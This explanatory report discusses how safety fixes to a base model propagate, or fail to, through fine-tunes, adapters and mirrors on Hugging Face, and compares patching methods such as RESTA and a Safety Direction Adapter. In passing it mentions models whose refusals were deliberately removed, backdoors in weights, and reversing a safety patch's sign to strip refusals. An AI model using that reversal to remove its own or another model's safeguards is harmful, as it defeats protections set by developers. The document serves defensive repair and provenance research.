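A publisher can also withdraw a model without offering a replacement. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face. Its developers had trained it on LAION's collection of links to online images, in which Stanford researchers had found child abuse material. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the Stanford group had identified the model as the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. LAION released a cleaned-up collection at about the same time. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, commended it and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

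Runway gave a different reason, describing the removal as a planned deprecation of research models and code that it had not been actively maintaining. The removal is therefore an example of what a withdrawal does, but it doesn't prove that Runway was responding to the Stanford findings.

The withdrawal first affected people and programs that used the old address. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to train a model and assumed that their licence status had caused the 404 error. Another user explained that the repository no longer existed and gave the address of one with the same content. On a derivative's page, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, warned others to switch to something else. The documentation page *stable-diffusion-v1.5* for Xinference, a program for running models, still listed the deleted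 repository as the model's identifier.

Adapters that pointed to Runway's repository had the same problem, unless the user already had a copy of the base model or supplied another address. Withdrawing a base model as a safety measure therefore disables adapters, the smallest derivatives, but leaves full fine-tunes and merges working, including any that publishers made specifically for explicit images.

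Within days, the model was also available again under another name. A community account, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, describes its contents as legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models and last changed its copy on 7 September 2024. An early version of the account's page showed 3.77 million downloads for the main model, and a later version showed 2.36 million. Downloads of a companion model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, dropped from 3.31 million to 476,000. These counts can fall because they cover only a recent period.

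Other copies exist, including one from flishh, whose *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* still describes the repository as a mirror of Runway's. No complete count of such copies seems to exist, and a count would not include the ones people saved to their own computers.

Re-uploading a withdrawn base model lets researchers repeat old experiments, and adapters work again once somebody updates the base model's address. Chen and colleagues found that deleted bases disrupted an average of 1,440 chains a week in spring 2025, and they recommend keeping local mirrors of important base models. But mirroring a harmful model keeps it in circulation, and the people who run the mirror may be unable to correct the model; the community account, for example, lists only one member.

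### Delays between GitHub and the hub

Even a publisher who maintains a model in two places may fail to copy changes from one to the other. Many research groups develop a model's code on GitHub and publish the finished model on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared the records on both platforms for 325 model families with 904 variants on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face.

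The average can include only changes that had some counterpart on the hub, so it leaves out the fixes that never reached the hub. The researchers also sorted the families by how activity on the two sites lined up over time. The most common of the eight patterns, found in 39.4% of families, was little overlap and long delays, often because work continued on one site after it had stopped on the other.

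For example, the Hugging Face repository for cahya/bert-base-indonesian-522M, an Indonesian version of BERT, was created on 23 June 2020 and not changed until 22 September. Over the summer, its publisher made many changes on GitHub, including corrections to model names and a change to the base model in the code. When they resumed work on the hub, they carried over only a few of these changes, mostly settings and converted weights, so some of the information there stayed out of date.

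The researchers measured only the timing of commits, so a commit on the hub two weeks after one on GitHub did not necessarily contain the same change. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on the true gap. The setting is also the most favourable one for passing on fixes, because the same people often run both repositories. A fix that has to pass from Tarn to a student and then to a hobbyist depends on people who may never have been in touch.

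### A ceiling on how many derivatives took a fix

Nobody has measured how many derivatives take a correction from their base, but the published update counts allow a rough ceiling. A fine-tune, quantization or merge can take a fix in place only if its publisher changes the repository. Chen and colleagues found such changes in 37,685 of 540,838 derivatives over seventeen weeks. If every one of those updates had been the fix,

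share corrected = 37,685 ÷ 540,838 ≈ 7.0%

and 93.0% would still lack it.

Meta-Llama-3-8B had 9,260 recorded descendants in June 2025. At the same rate of about 7% in seventeen weeks, publishers would have updated about 645 of them and left about 8,615 unchanged. Far fewer than 645 would have been corrected, since most updates have nothing to do with the base model.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some could be wrong in the other direction:

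- The family's publishers are as active as the average on the hub. The rates for different types of derivative are close enough that a family's mix makes little difference.
- The count catches every repair. It actually misses those whose commit titles lack its keywords.
- Publishers put the fix in the old repository. Someone who uploads a corrected model under a new name does not appear in the count, although the old model stays online with its flaw.
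- No derivative gets the fix automatically.

The last assumption is the most important, because it fails for adapters without a fixed revision. According to Wei and colleagues' count of February 2026, about 36% of the hub's recorded derivatives were adapters. If a family had the same proportion, and every adapter loaded the corrected base, the ceiling would rise to

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.07 ≈ 0.40

About 60% of the family would then still lack the fix. The 93% figure is therefore best used only for derivatives that contain their own weights and adapters whose publishers have pinned the base model.

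If 7% of the remaining models received an update in every seventeen-week period, about 20% would have had one after a year. The actual share is probably lower, since many publishers make all their changes shortly after the first upload and then stop.

The share of derivatives that keep a flaw also doesn't measure the share of users affected, because models early in a chain are downloaded far more often. When Chen and colleagues divided each chain into three equal parts, models in the first part averaged 469,382 downloads and those in the last part averaged 1,029. A fix to the base model could therefore reach most of a family's downloads even if nearly all the derivatives kept the flaw. This would not hold for families in which a repackaged copy is more popular than the original, as with some GGUF versions on the hub's trending list.

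### The missing study

No published study seems to have followed a safety fix or other correction from a base model through the models descended from it. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research on commit histories did not examine how updates affect other models, and their own update counts do not show this either.

A study of this kind would start with a correction that has a known date and leaves a recognisable trace. The stop tokens in Phi-4 and the header entry in Llama 3 files would both work, since a program can read them in seconds. The researchers would list every derivative that existed on the day of the correction, add undeclared ones by comparing weights, and keep those that had the flaw. They would then draw a random sample of about 400 derivatives of each type.

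The researchers would then check each model monthly for at least a year and record whether its publisher had corrected it, released a corrected version elsewhere, deleted it, or done nothing. Survival curves like those in the npm research could show how quickly corrections arrived. For derivatives two or more steps from the base, the researchers would also record what happened to each parent. Otherwise they could not tell whether a hobbyist had ignored a corrected parent or never had one.

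Researchers can trace many changes to small files in retrospect, because each repository's history dates them. But deleted models leave no history, so if publishers tend to delete flawed models instead of repairing them, a study of the models that remain would miss this. Regular snapshots from the day of the correction would avoid the problem.

Corrected weights are harder to recognise, since every fine-tune changes the numbers anyway. But if both versions of the base are available, researchers can work out which one a fine-tune started from. Let *W*₀ be the old weights, *W*₁ the corrected ones and *F* the fine-tune's, each written as one long list of numbers. Then calculate

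*t* = (*F* − *W*₀)·(*W*₁ − *W*₀) ÷ |*W*₁ − *W*₀|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Dividing by the squared length of the correction gives the share of the correction that the fine-tune contains. A value near 0 suggests that the fine-tune was made from the old base, and a value near 1 suggests the new one.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and Tarn's correction changes them from 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.54 and 0.17. Tarn-Clinic has 0.51 and 0.21, which gives *t* = 0.04, so it comes from the old base. If the student retrained it from the corrected base and got 0.55 and 0.18, *t* would be 1.04. With billions of weights, the changes from fine-tuning should mostly cancel out in this sum, unless they point in the same direction as the correction.

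A model built on the corrected base may still be flawed, and an old fine-tune may have lost the flaw through its own training. The researchers would therefore also have to ask every model in the sample the dosage questions, before and after the correction. They would need a comparison group of derivatives of a base that nobody had corrected. If those improved over the year as well, some of the improvement in Tarn's family would have happened without the fix.

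## Transferring a safety fix to an existing fine-tune

When Tarn corrects Tarn-8B, Tarn-Clinic keeps its old weights, and the student who could retrain it has left. Someone else may still be able to repair it, because the original base, the corrected base and the fine-tune are all public. Anyone can work out what Tarn changed in the base and make the same change to Tarn-Clinic.

### Adding the correction to the fine-tune

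A short program subtracts the original base's weights from the corrected ones and adds the difference to the derivative:

*θ*new = *θ*derivative + *λ*(*θ*corrected − *θ*original)

Each *θ* is a model's full set of weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the fix. At *λ* = 1, the fine-tuned model gets the full correction. Applying the fix requires no training data, because it only involves adding and subtracting weights.

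Suppose again that the models have two weights. The table shows two versions of Tarn-Clinic, one whose training is compatible with Tarn's correction and one whose training conflicts with it.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn-8B, original | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Tarn-8B, corrected | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Difference | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Compatible Tarn-Clinic | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| The same model with the fix, *λ* = 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
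| Conflicting Tarn-Clinic | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| The same model with the fix, *λ* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the compatible case, the student's training had raised both weights by 0.01. The patched weights are 0.01 above those of the corrected base, so the model has both the correction and the medical training.

In the conflicting case, the student's training had moved the weights in exactly the opposite direction to the correction, so no value of *λ* keeps both the medical training and the correction. The patch turns Tarn-Clinic back into the original Tarn-8B, which confuses the units and was not trained on medical letters. Doubling *λ* gives 0.54 and 0.17, the same values as the corrected Tarn-8B, which also lacks the medical training.

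In a model with billions of weights, the fix and the fine-tune normally conflict only in part. Their changes can also interfere without cancelling, because the effect of one weight depends on many others. Only testing the patched model shows whether the fix worked and what it made worse.

### What the method needs

The base model and the fine-tune must have the same architecture, so that every weight in the base has a counterpart in the fine-tune. Most fine-tunes meet this requirement, but some publishers add layers or enlarge the vocabulary. The person applying the patch must also know which base model the fine-tune came from, either from the model card or by comparing weights, because a patch made for a different model would damage the fine-tune without fixing it.

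They also need both versions of the base. If Tarn uploads the corrected weights over the old ones, the earlier commit normally remains available. If Tarn deletes the repository to stop people from downloading the flawed model, nobody without a copy can calculate the difference between the two versions. Tarn could avoid this by publishing the difference as a separate file.

The correction must also be a modification of the old weights. If Tarn trained a replacement from scratch, weights at the same position in the two files would no longer have the same function. Researchers have proposed several methods to get around this. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) covers separately trained models of the same design, and *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) covers models of different widths. Both methods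 are meant to transfer a skill to a new model, a looser goal than removing one particular fault.

A merged model needs a smaller correction. If a merge is 30% Tarn-8B, swapping in the corrected base would change each weight by 30% of the correction, so *λ* should be 0.3. For Tarn-Clinic-4bit, it is better to patch the full-precision Tarn-Clinic and quantize the result, because rounding could erase a small correction made directly to the 4-bit weights. Quantizing the patched model may still erase part of the correction, so the new 4-bit version needs its own test.

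### Whether the fine-tuning survives

At *λ* = 1 the formula can also be written as

*θ*new = *θ*corrected + (*θ*derivative − *θ*original)

Adding the fix to the fine-tune therefore gives the same model as adding the fine-tuning to the corrected base. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who took the second approach to avoid retraining whenever a new base comes out.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning transfer between two versions of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3.0 from those of its chat version, Llama 3.0 Instruct, and added the difference to the weights of the pretrained Llama 3.1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

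| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge | School science | Graduate science | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 64.9 | 82.4 | 31.5 | 81.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 36.4 | 66.8 | 79.2 | 21.9 | 56.6 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 with the 3.0 fine-tuning added | 83.3 | 65.1 | 82.9 | 32.6 | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 | 31.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |

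Patching would replace the old fine-tune in the top row with the transferred one. The transferred model scored 1.3 points lower in school maths but slightly or clearly higher on everything else, so the fine-tuning survived the change of base. Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct is far better at competition maths, but most of that gain seems to come from better fine-tuning, since the older base scored 44.7 on the same test when the researchers added the 3.1 fine-tuning to it.

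The two pretrained models had nearly the same scores to begin with, so these results are weak evidence of whether an improvement in the base reaches the fine-tune. In a more informative experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on three languages, using about 15,000 examples each for Malagasy and Sinhala and 16,700 for Turkish. They then added each resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct and tested the models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

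| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct with the fine-tuning added | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Meta had improved the base model by almost ten points in Sinhala, and the transferred model kept nearly all of that gain. In Turkish, the transferred model kept the full benefit of the fine-tuning. These results are encouraging for Tarn, although improving a model's general performance in a language is different from removing a specific error.

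The method can also fail badly. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights, and treated them as successive releases. They fine-tuned each on 220,000 maths examples and transferred the resulting weight changes from one checkpoint to another. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% in school maths before fine-tuning and 75.5% after being fine-tuned directly.

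| Where the fine-tuning came from | Score of the last checkpoint with it added |
|---|---|
| 6,000 training steps earlier | 77.1% |
| 12,000 steps earlier, at the end of the first training stage | 70.3% |
| The middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| Early in the first stage | 19.6% |

Transferring fine-tuning from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as fine-tuning the model directly, but transferring it from a distant one ruined the model. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two base models must be close enough that every model on the straight line between their weights still works. A brief correction of Tarn-8B would probably meet this condition, but months of further training might not.

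### Adapters that survive an update

If an adapter has no fixed revision, the same addition happens automatically whenever the loading software fetches a new base. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by training LoRA adapters on Qwen2-7B and InternLM2-7B, then loading them on the next version of each model. It also introduced and tested Trans-PEFT, a training method designed to make adapters less sensitive to such updates.

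| Base and test | Old adapter on old base | Old adapter on new base | Trans-PEFT adapter on new base | Adapter retrained on new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, common sense (average of eight tests) | 84.1 | 69.1 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen, school maths | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen, programming (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| InternLM, school maths | 74.4 | 39.5 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
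| InternLM, programming (HumanEval) | 47.6 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 |

The ordinary adapters lost about half their accuracy in school maths but improved at programming, because the new bases were better at it. A software firm that tested its adapter on only one kind of task could easily miss the damage. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports a similar loss for old adapters on versions of Llama 3.1 that had been pretrained further.

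Trans-PEFT is based on a comparison of the layers in the old and new models. The attention layers behaved much the same after the update, but the feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's knowledge, had changed. During training, the method therefore randomly switches off parts of the feed-forward layers, and sometimes a whole layer, so that the adapter learns not to depend on details that an update might change.

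Across seven base models and 12 datasets, Gu and colleagues found that such adapters mostly kept their performance without retraining, with some exceptions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the Qwen adapter scored 73.1 on the old base and 63.3 on the new one with Trans-PEFT, compared with 18.1 for the ordinary adapter.

The updates in these tests were major releases, so a narrow safety correction should do less harm. But Trans-PEFT has to be part of the original training. The firm behind Tarn-Contracts could use it to protect its next adapter, but it can't help an existing adapter whose publisher is already gone.

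### Whether the fix arrives

The best evidence that a change to a base model can reach other people's fine-tunes comes from research on proving model ownership. A developer can train a secret question and answer into a model as a fingerprint, then use it later to prove where a copy came from. In *Fingerprint Vector*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that fingerprinting a base model does not fingerprint its existing derivatives. They fingerprinted Llama-2-7B, calculated the difference in weights from the original, and added that difference to eight of its fine-tunes, including three public ones (Vicuna, WizardMath and Tulu).

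With one kind of fingerprint, all eight models gave the secret answer every time. With another, the base model and the fine-tunes gave it 87.5% of the time, except for Vicuna (100%) and Tulu (62.5%). However, a fingerprint is a new response to a very unusual input, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb it. Removing a behavior that the fine-tune relies on in normal use may be harder.

Safety patches have had more mixed results. RESTA, a 2024 method, uses the formula above but replaces the flawed base with a chat model that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. They subtract this model from the safe original and add the difference to fine-tunes. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied RESTA to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on harmful examples. The share of safe answers rose from 18% to 99% in one version but only from 10% to 15% in another,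 and it fell from 11% to 8% in the third.

Increasing the strength can make a model worse at its task. In another test, no single *λ* suited both a harmful fine-tune and a harmless dialogue-summarising model. A stronger RESTA patch raised the harmful model's safety from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the same strength cut the summarising model's score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

Li and colleagues suggest training a better patch instead. They repeatedly make the base a little less safe, as a careless fine-tune might, and train a small adapter to restore refusals at each stage without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. They use the same finished patch for every fine-tune of that base. It brought safety to at least 94% in all the main tests and changed task scores by at most 1.7 points. However, the researchers made all the fine-tunes they tested, so the result may not hold for the more varied models on a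 hub.

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) also reuses one patch across a model family, but uses a few examples to adjust the patch's strength in each layer for each fine-tune. Averaged over five families, this cut the rate of successful attacks by 11.48 percentage points and left accuracy almost unchanged. Llama-3-8B improved least, by 2.8 to 7.7 points depending on the task.

One patch may not suit every derivative. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of adapters for eight professional fields, including medicine and law, one with safety examples and one without. They then compared the weight differences between the safe and unsafe adapters across fields. These differences were nearly unrelated from one field to another, with an average similarity of 0.028 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

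A shared patch could still work despite this result, because different changes to the weights can produce the same behaviour. The researchers also started from pretrained models that had never learned to refuse, while Li and colleagues were restoring refusals that a chat model had partly lost, which may be easier.

Arazzi and colleagues built a program that calculates a different correction for each adapter. It cut the rate of successful attacks from about 70% to 13% on adapters they made themselves. On 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, it cut the rate of harmful and coherent answers only from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two adapters did not improve at all. Other results based on laboratory fine-tunes may also overstate how well a fix works on publicly shared ones.

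### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested their patch mainly on models that other people had published. It needs no corrected base and no training. They run the original chat model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal state at the end of each prompt. In each layer, the average state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones gives a direction *v*, which they scale to length 1. The patch then changes some of the layer's weight matrices:

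*W*new = *W* + *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

This strengthens the matrix's contribution along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. With *λ* = 0.2, a contribution of 5 in that direction becomes 6. For the smaller models, finding the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics card. The result is a small adapter that works with any fine-tune of the same base, and users can remove it.

The researchers chose well-documented models from Hugging Face, including some whose publishers had deliberately removed the refusals. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on 15 public benchmarks, with higher scores being better. The table shows the average score before and after the patch, using one of the two versions the researchers recommend.

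| Family | Models | Safety | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

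(One of the eight small Llama models is Meta's own pretrained version, not a fine-tune.)

Safety improved in all four families, and in the small Llama models it rose above the original chat model's 55.8. The main drawback was more refusals of harmless requests, in all four families. The largest models had the biggest increase in these refusals and also lost 2.5 points of general ability, so their average over the four scores fell slightly. The small Llama models' general ability score did not change, but it was so low from the start that this is only weak evidence that the fix preserves general ability.

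Averages also hide individual failures. Three of the eight small Llama models got worse overall: code-instruct by 2.0 points, Vikhr-Instruct by 1.8 and CyberXP by 1.1. Vikhr-Instruct's safety rose by only 0.5 points, while its acceptance of harmless requests fell by 4.8. Calculating the direction with a different set of harmless prompts turned its overall loss into a gain of 0.5, but someone had to test the model to find out that it needed different prompts.

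A safety score alone can mislead, because a model that refuses nearly every request can score well and still be of little use. A more forceful version of the patch raised the Qwen3-1.7B models' score on cyberattacks from 60.1 to 86.8, but it also cut their acceptance of harmless requests from 26.3 to 4.6.

The smaller differences are uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using a single judge could turn some of the safety gains into losses. The researchers took the prompts for finding the direction from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, without reusing any, and did not try jailbreaks designed to defeat the patch.

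Han and Takahashi also ran RESTA on the same eight small Llama models, the closest thing to a field test of the weight-difference formula. Safety rose to 56.7, somewhat less than with their own patch. Acceptance of harmless requests improved slightly, to 31.6. The average over the four scores was 38.4 for both methods.

Their patch can only strengthen a tendency that the original chat model already has, such as refusing. It would not fix how Tarn-8B handles micrograms, because the model has no correct behavior to strengthen. Tarn would have to produce corrected weights to fix that, and nobody seems to have added a real correction of this kind to derivatives from a hub yet.

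### Repeating the fine-tune

The alternative is to repeat the student's fine-tuning on the corrected base. Conflicts like the one in the two-weight example would matter less, because training adjusts the weights until the model does the task well. But the training could also weaken the fix, just as fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the new Tarn-Clinic would need the same tests as a patched model.

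The usual obstacle is missing data. Arazzi and colleagues list three reasons for this: the owner keeps the data secret, privacy rules forbid sharing it, or somebody deleted it when the storage period ended. Any of these could apply to the medical letters. A model card may also leave out settings such as the learning rate, and different settings can produce a noticeably different model.

| Method | What it needs | Use for an orphaned fine-tune |
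|---|---|---|
| Repeating the fine-tune | corrected base, original data and settings, computing time | possible only if the data survives |
| Adding the weight difference | both versions of the base | possible for any flaw that Tarn has corrected in the weights |
| Trans-PEFT | a publisher who used it from the start | none, since it protects only adapters trained that way |
| Safety Direction Adapter | the original chat model and test prompts | possible, but only for refusals |

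Someone without the original letters could have the old Tarn-Clinic summarise new ones, then train the corrected base on those summaries. *Heirloom* (2026) takes a similar approach to personal adapters on phones, where the new model learns from the old one without stored labels. The old Tarn-Clinic's summaries contain the microgram error, so the new model could learn it too. To prevent this, the new letters would have to leave out doses, or a person would have to correct the doses in the summaries.

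Patching and training also work well together. When Lin and colleagues added an old fine-tuning difference to a new checkpoint and then trained it on the maths examples as usual, the model generally learned faster and ended up better than one trained without the added difference. Training also repaired the failed transfers, and the checkpoint that had dropped to 19.6% reached 78.6%. If the student left behind even a small part of the data, a volunteer could patch Tarn-Clinic first and then train it on that data to repair any damage.

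### Who could apply a patch

A hospital that depends on Tarn-Clinic has the strongest reason to patch it. It can download the three models, run the program, test the result on its own letters and use it privately, without asking the student or Tarn. But each hospital would have to learn about the flaw and repeat the work, and smaller users may have nobody who can do it.

A volunteer could do the work once and upload the result. Users would have to trust a stranger's file, but they could check it more easily than most, and in a way that isn't possible for a retrained model. Anyone with the same three models can repeat the sum and confirm that the weights match, apart from small rounding differences.

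Tarn is better placed than either, because it knows exactly what it changed. It could publish the difference along with a script, or patch the most popular derivatives itself. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a lighter method, in which the vendor sends customers a short learned prefix. The software puts this prefix in front of every input and leaves the weights unchanged. A prefix made for Tarn-8B might have less effect on Tarn-Clinic, but trying it would take little effort.

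Hugging Face could do the arithmetic for thousands of derivatives and offer each result as a pull request, as its bot does with safetensors files. This would require more care than converting a file format, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. Replacing the weights without the publisher's consent would alter a model that other people had tested, and some derivatives would get worse.

Han and Takahashi also worry that somebody could reverse the sign of a safety patch and use it to remove refusals. They therefore plan to release their adapters in stages, after a review of possible misuse. Withholding an ordinary weight difference would achieve less, because anyone with both versions of the base model can calculate it.

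### Testing the patched model

Whoever applies the patch should compare the old and patched versions of Tarn-Clinic on the flaw, on the model's special task and on ordinary requests. To test for the flaw, they could ask several hundred questions about doses. If a patched model makes no mistakes on *n* independent questions, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 questions. This estimate applies only to questions like those in the test.

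The special task is harder for an outsider to test without the student's test letters or the right answers, but the old model can serve as a reference. The two versions should write much the same summaries of letters that mention no doses, so a doctor only needs to read those that differ. Testers should choose *λ* on one set of questions and report results on another, or the chosen value will look better than it is.

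Han and Takahashi want this kind of measurement before any high-risk release. They accept an untested patch only where little is at stake, or as a stopgap until somebody can test it.

### Why the old copy stays in use

Even a patch that passes every test produces a separate model and leaves the old one unchanged. Only the student can change Tarn-Clinic's repository, so programs that use the old address will keep downloading the flawed weights.

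The volunteer's copy starts with no downloads and no links from other pages, so people searching the hub may still find the flawed model first. If Tarn finds another error and the volunteer no longer maintains the patched copy, that copy will also be an orphaned derivative.

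## Warnings, licence terms and legal duties

A patched copy of Tarn-Clinic helps only the people who hear about it. Suppose a hospital installed the original two years ago, and its letter system still fetches the weights from the student's repository. The hospital will learn of Tarn's correction to the base model only if somebody recognises that Tarn-Clinic was built on that model and tells the hospital, and nobody is currently responsible for doing this.

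### What users can see on the hub

Tarn can describe the error on its model card and link to the corrected model in the new_version field. Few publishers use that field, and those who do cannot give a reason for the new version in it, so a successor that fixes a dangerous fault looks the same as one that is just faster. Both notices appear on Tarn-8B's page, but the hospital uses Tarn-Clinic, and only the student can edit that model's card.

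Text from a base model's card is often missing from the cards of models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues compared the cards of parent and child models and found that the parent's was about twice as long on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. They did not track which passages went missing. These could easily include a warning about doses, especially if the student let the training software write the card.

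The discussion page is more useful for an orphaned derivative because anyone with an account can post there. Tarn, or a nurse who has noticed the error, can leave a warning under Tarn-Clinic without the student's help, unless the student has switched discussions off. But the hospital's program downloads the files directly, so its staff may never see the post. Explicit notices seemed to help with abandoned npm packages, but npm can show them during installation.

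### Public identifiers for flaws

CVE is a shared numbering system for software security flaws. Each record describes one flaw and names the product and versions it affects, so a scanner can compare the records with the software installed on a computer. The records with 2026 identifiers for flaws in Transformers and Diffusers all name a library as the affected product. A scanner checking for these flaws would pass a machine with fully updated libraries even if it still ran the original Tarn-Clinic.

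The CVE system is poorly suited to flaws in model weights. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hidden command in a pickle file fits that definition, and a backdoor in the weights arguably does too. The microgram error does not, because it harms a patient without an attack. Jailbreaks are a borderline case, because an attacker is involved but often gets only an answer that the developer wanted the model to withhold.

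Even a backdoor would be awkward to record. Tarn could list the affected commits of Tarn-8B, but Tarn-Clinic is a separate product with its own repository and commits. Either somebody has to add every descendant to the record, or the scanner needs data on which models descend from which.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now have fields for AI models, and a CycloneDX entry can include a pedigree that names a component's ancestors. The hospital's supplier could therefore record that the letter system contains a particular commit of Tarn-Clinic, and that Tarn-Clinic descends from Tarn-8B. When Tarn announced the error, the supplier could search its lists for Tarn-8B and find the letter system in seconds.

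Such a list covers where people run a model after downloading it, which the hub cannot see. However, the supplier will probably copy the model's ancestors from the base_model field on the model card. If the student left that field empty, the bill of materials would list Tarn-Clinic with no parent, and the search would find nothing.

### The 2024 provenance proposal

In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) show how much work this search takes by hand. They started from PLIP, a model that relates medical images to text. PLIP's developers had trained it partly on Twitter posts, and Twitter had since changed its rules on data use. The developers had also used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, where Stanford researchers later found child abuse material. Nobody has shown that any of this material was among the 32,000 images, but the developers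 had not filtered rigorously for it.

The researchers then looked for other models that relied on PLIP by reading papers, model cards and training documentation in various formats. They found at least four in published medical research. Reviewing each downstream model took at least two hours, and the whole exercise took more than 60. Reviewing the 13,724 recorded descendants of Llama-3.1-8B at two hours each would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. Many of those models have so little documentation that the review would be quicker but less conclusive.

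Wang and colleagues propose replacing this reading with a file they call a unified model record. It lists a model's upstream models, datasets and evaluation results in a standard format, and has its own version number. A fine-tune's record can inherit most of its parent's entries, so the publisher has less to write. The records are kept in a public repository with a central index, much like packages on npm. Someone other than the model's author can maintain a record, so a volunteer could write one for an orphaned derivative. Companies can keep private records and combine them with the public ones.

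In the Tarn family, a warning could travel like this:

1. Tarn publishes a record for Tarn-8B. A volunteer publishes one for Tarn-Clinic that names Tarn-8B as its parent, and the hobbyist publishes one for Tarn-Clinic-4bit.
2. The hospital keeps a private record of its letter system, which names Tarn-Clinic.
3. Tarn discovers the error and flags the affected version of Tarn-8B.
4. The index follows the links down the tree and alerts the people responsible for Tarn-Clinic and Tarn-Clinic-4bit.
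5. The hospital's software regularly follows the links up the tree from its private record, as npm's audit command does for packages, and finds the flag.

The fifth step matters most for orphaned derivatives because the hospital's check does not depend on the student, who will not read an alert. The check needs only a correct chain of records, which other people can write.

The proposal was a proof of concept. The repository held just over 50 records when the paper appeared, and the researchers outline the alerts but did not test whether they reach the right people. Somebody would also have to decide who may flag a model. If only Tarn can flag Tarn-8B, it can block a warning by denying the fault. If anyone can flag the model, a competitor or a prankster could set off thousands of alerts.

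### Shared reports, and three objections to them

A later paper led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and shared infrastructure to distribute each report to everyone it may affect. The shared infrastructure would suit the jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues found working on unrelated models, because a lineage tree would not identify all the developers who need to know. But it depends on someone receiving the report, and an orphaned derivative has no maintainer to do so.

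One objection to any such system is the amount of computation it needs. Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods for inferring ancestry from weights would need millions of comparisons to cover a hub like Hugging Face, and most cannot handle merges. Checking each model against a short list of well-known bases, as modelDNA does, takes far less computation but misses any parent not on the list. Developers have shown little interest in the problem so far. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of prominent open models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, and found no mention of methods for tracing provenance. Some of these developers may use such methods without reporting it.

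The other two objections, false alarms and incomplete lineage, are easier to see with numbers. Suppose Tarn-8B has 100 descendants and 80 of them confuse the units. Publishers declare the base for 68.5% of derivatives, the rate Chen and colleagues found among popular text models. If the flaw is equally common in declared and undeclared derivatives, an alert to every recorded descendant gives this result:

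| | Has the flaw | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Base declared, so users get a warning | 55 | 14 |
| Base not declared, so they get none | 25 | 6 |

One warning in five is false, and nearly a third of the flawed models get no warning. If fine-tuning had removed the error from all but 20 of the 100 models in the family, four warnings in five would be false, and developers would soon ignore them.

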